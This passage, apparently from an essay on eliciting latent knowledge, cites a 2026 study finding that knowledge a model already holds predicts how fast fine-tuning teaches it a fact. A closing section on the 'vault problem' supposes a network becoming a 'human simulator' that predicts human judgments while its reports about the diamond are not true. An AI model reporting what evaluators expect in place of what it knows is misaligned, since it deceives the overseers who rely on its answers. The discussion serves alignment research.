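A model can also hold part of a fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained models to match medical terms with their catalog identifiers. The best predictor of how quickly a model learned a pair was whether it already had the answer in a form that its usual output didn't reliably show. A network that usually gets an employee's code wrong can similarly hold most of the code's bits. Fine-tuning on that code then supplies only the remaining bits, so it partly reveals the code and partly teaches it.

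Counting bits doesn't solve the vault problem. A network that had already learned how people interpret videos might need very few examples to become a human simulator. Its rapid learning would show that it could already predict human judgments, but not that its answers about the diamond were true.
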